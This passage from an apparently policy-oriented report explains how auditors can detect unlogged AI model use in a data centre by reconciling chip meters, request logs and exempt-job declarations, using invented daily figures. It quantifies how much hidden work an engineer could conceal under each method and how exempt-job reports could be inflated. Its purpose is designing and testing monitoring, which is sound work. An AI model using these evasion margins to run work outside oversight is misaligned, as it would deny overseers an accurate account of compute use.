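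### Comparing the meter with the log

Once the chips are in use, an auditor can look for unlogged work by checking whether the logged work accounts for all the time the chips were busy. This also works for older chips that have a meter but no receipt check. Ansari points out that cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing. A company running its own servers may have similar records, but an administrator could edit them, so the auditor would want readings from a meter that administrators don't control.

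Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The figures for one day, invented for this example, are:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Busy time according to the meters | 200,000 |
| Model requests in the log | 150,000 |
| Exempt jobs, as their users declared them | 38,000 |
| Start-up, health checks and failed jobs | 8,000 |
| Unexplained | 4,000 |

The gap of 4,000 chip-hours is 2% of the total, and it could hide 20 servers running all day at 192 chip-hours each. At the faster estimated speed, they would write 1.3 billion tokens a day. The engineer needs only one of them for 3.6 hours to write her 10,000 documents, which uses 29 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of the gap.

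An honest company could easily have a gap of this size. The log records requests, which the auditor has to convert into chip-hours. To do that, she has to estimate how busy the servers were, because the same answer takes about 12 times as many chip-hours when a server handles one conversation at a time as when it handles 25 at once. An error of 2.7% in her estimate for the logged requests alone would account for all 4,000 chip-hours.

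Collecting data for longer improves detection very slowly. If the daily error varied at random with a standard deviation of 1%, or 2,000 chip-hours, the auditor would need about 980 days of data before one secret server running constantly stood out by three standard deviations. Even that much data would not be enough if her estimates had a constant bias.

#### Smaller units and better measures

Comparing each server separately works much better. A server that was busy all day with nothing in the log would stand out, so the engineer would have to hide her work among logged requests. With a 2% error in the comparison, she could still hide about 29 minutes of use a day on each server. At the faster speed, that is enough for 1.3 million tokens, so she could write all her documents in a day by using eight servers.

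The auditor could also count operations instead of hours. A token of Mistral Large 4 takes about 104 billion operations however many conversations share the server, so operations convert to tokens with far more certainty than hours do. If the count were accurate to 0.1%, the error on a busy server would hide about 66,000 tokens a day. The engineer would then need about 150 servers to finish in a day, or one server for five months. The log's total would also have to include the operations used to read each request, and that total is harder to predict when a service reuses work from earlier requests.

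Exempt jobs are a bigger weakness because the auditor must rely on the user's report of how much work they involved. Overstating that work by 10% would hide 3,800 chip-hours. The auditor could rerun a random sample of these jobs and compare the results, which would catch large exaggerations but probably not one inflated job among thousands.

These comparisons cover only chips that report to a meter. To find a server that isn't on the network, someone has to walk through the building and check serial numbers against a list of what the company bought.

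The reviewer can measure how well the whole process works by planting unlogged jobs. With the company's permission, she would run jobs of various sizes on a few servers with the check switched off, without telling the auditors which days or machines she had chosen. If the auditors found a job that used 1,000 chip-hours but missed one that used 29 chip-hours, they would also have missed the engineer.
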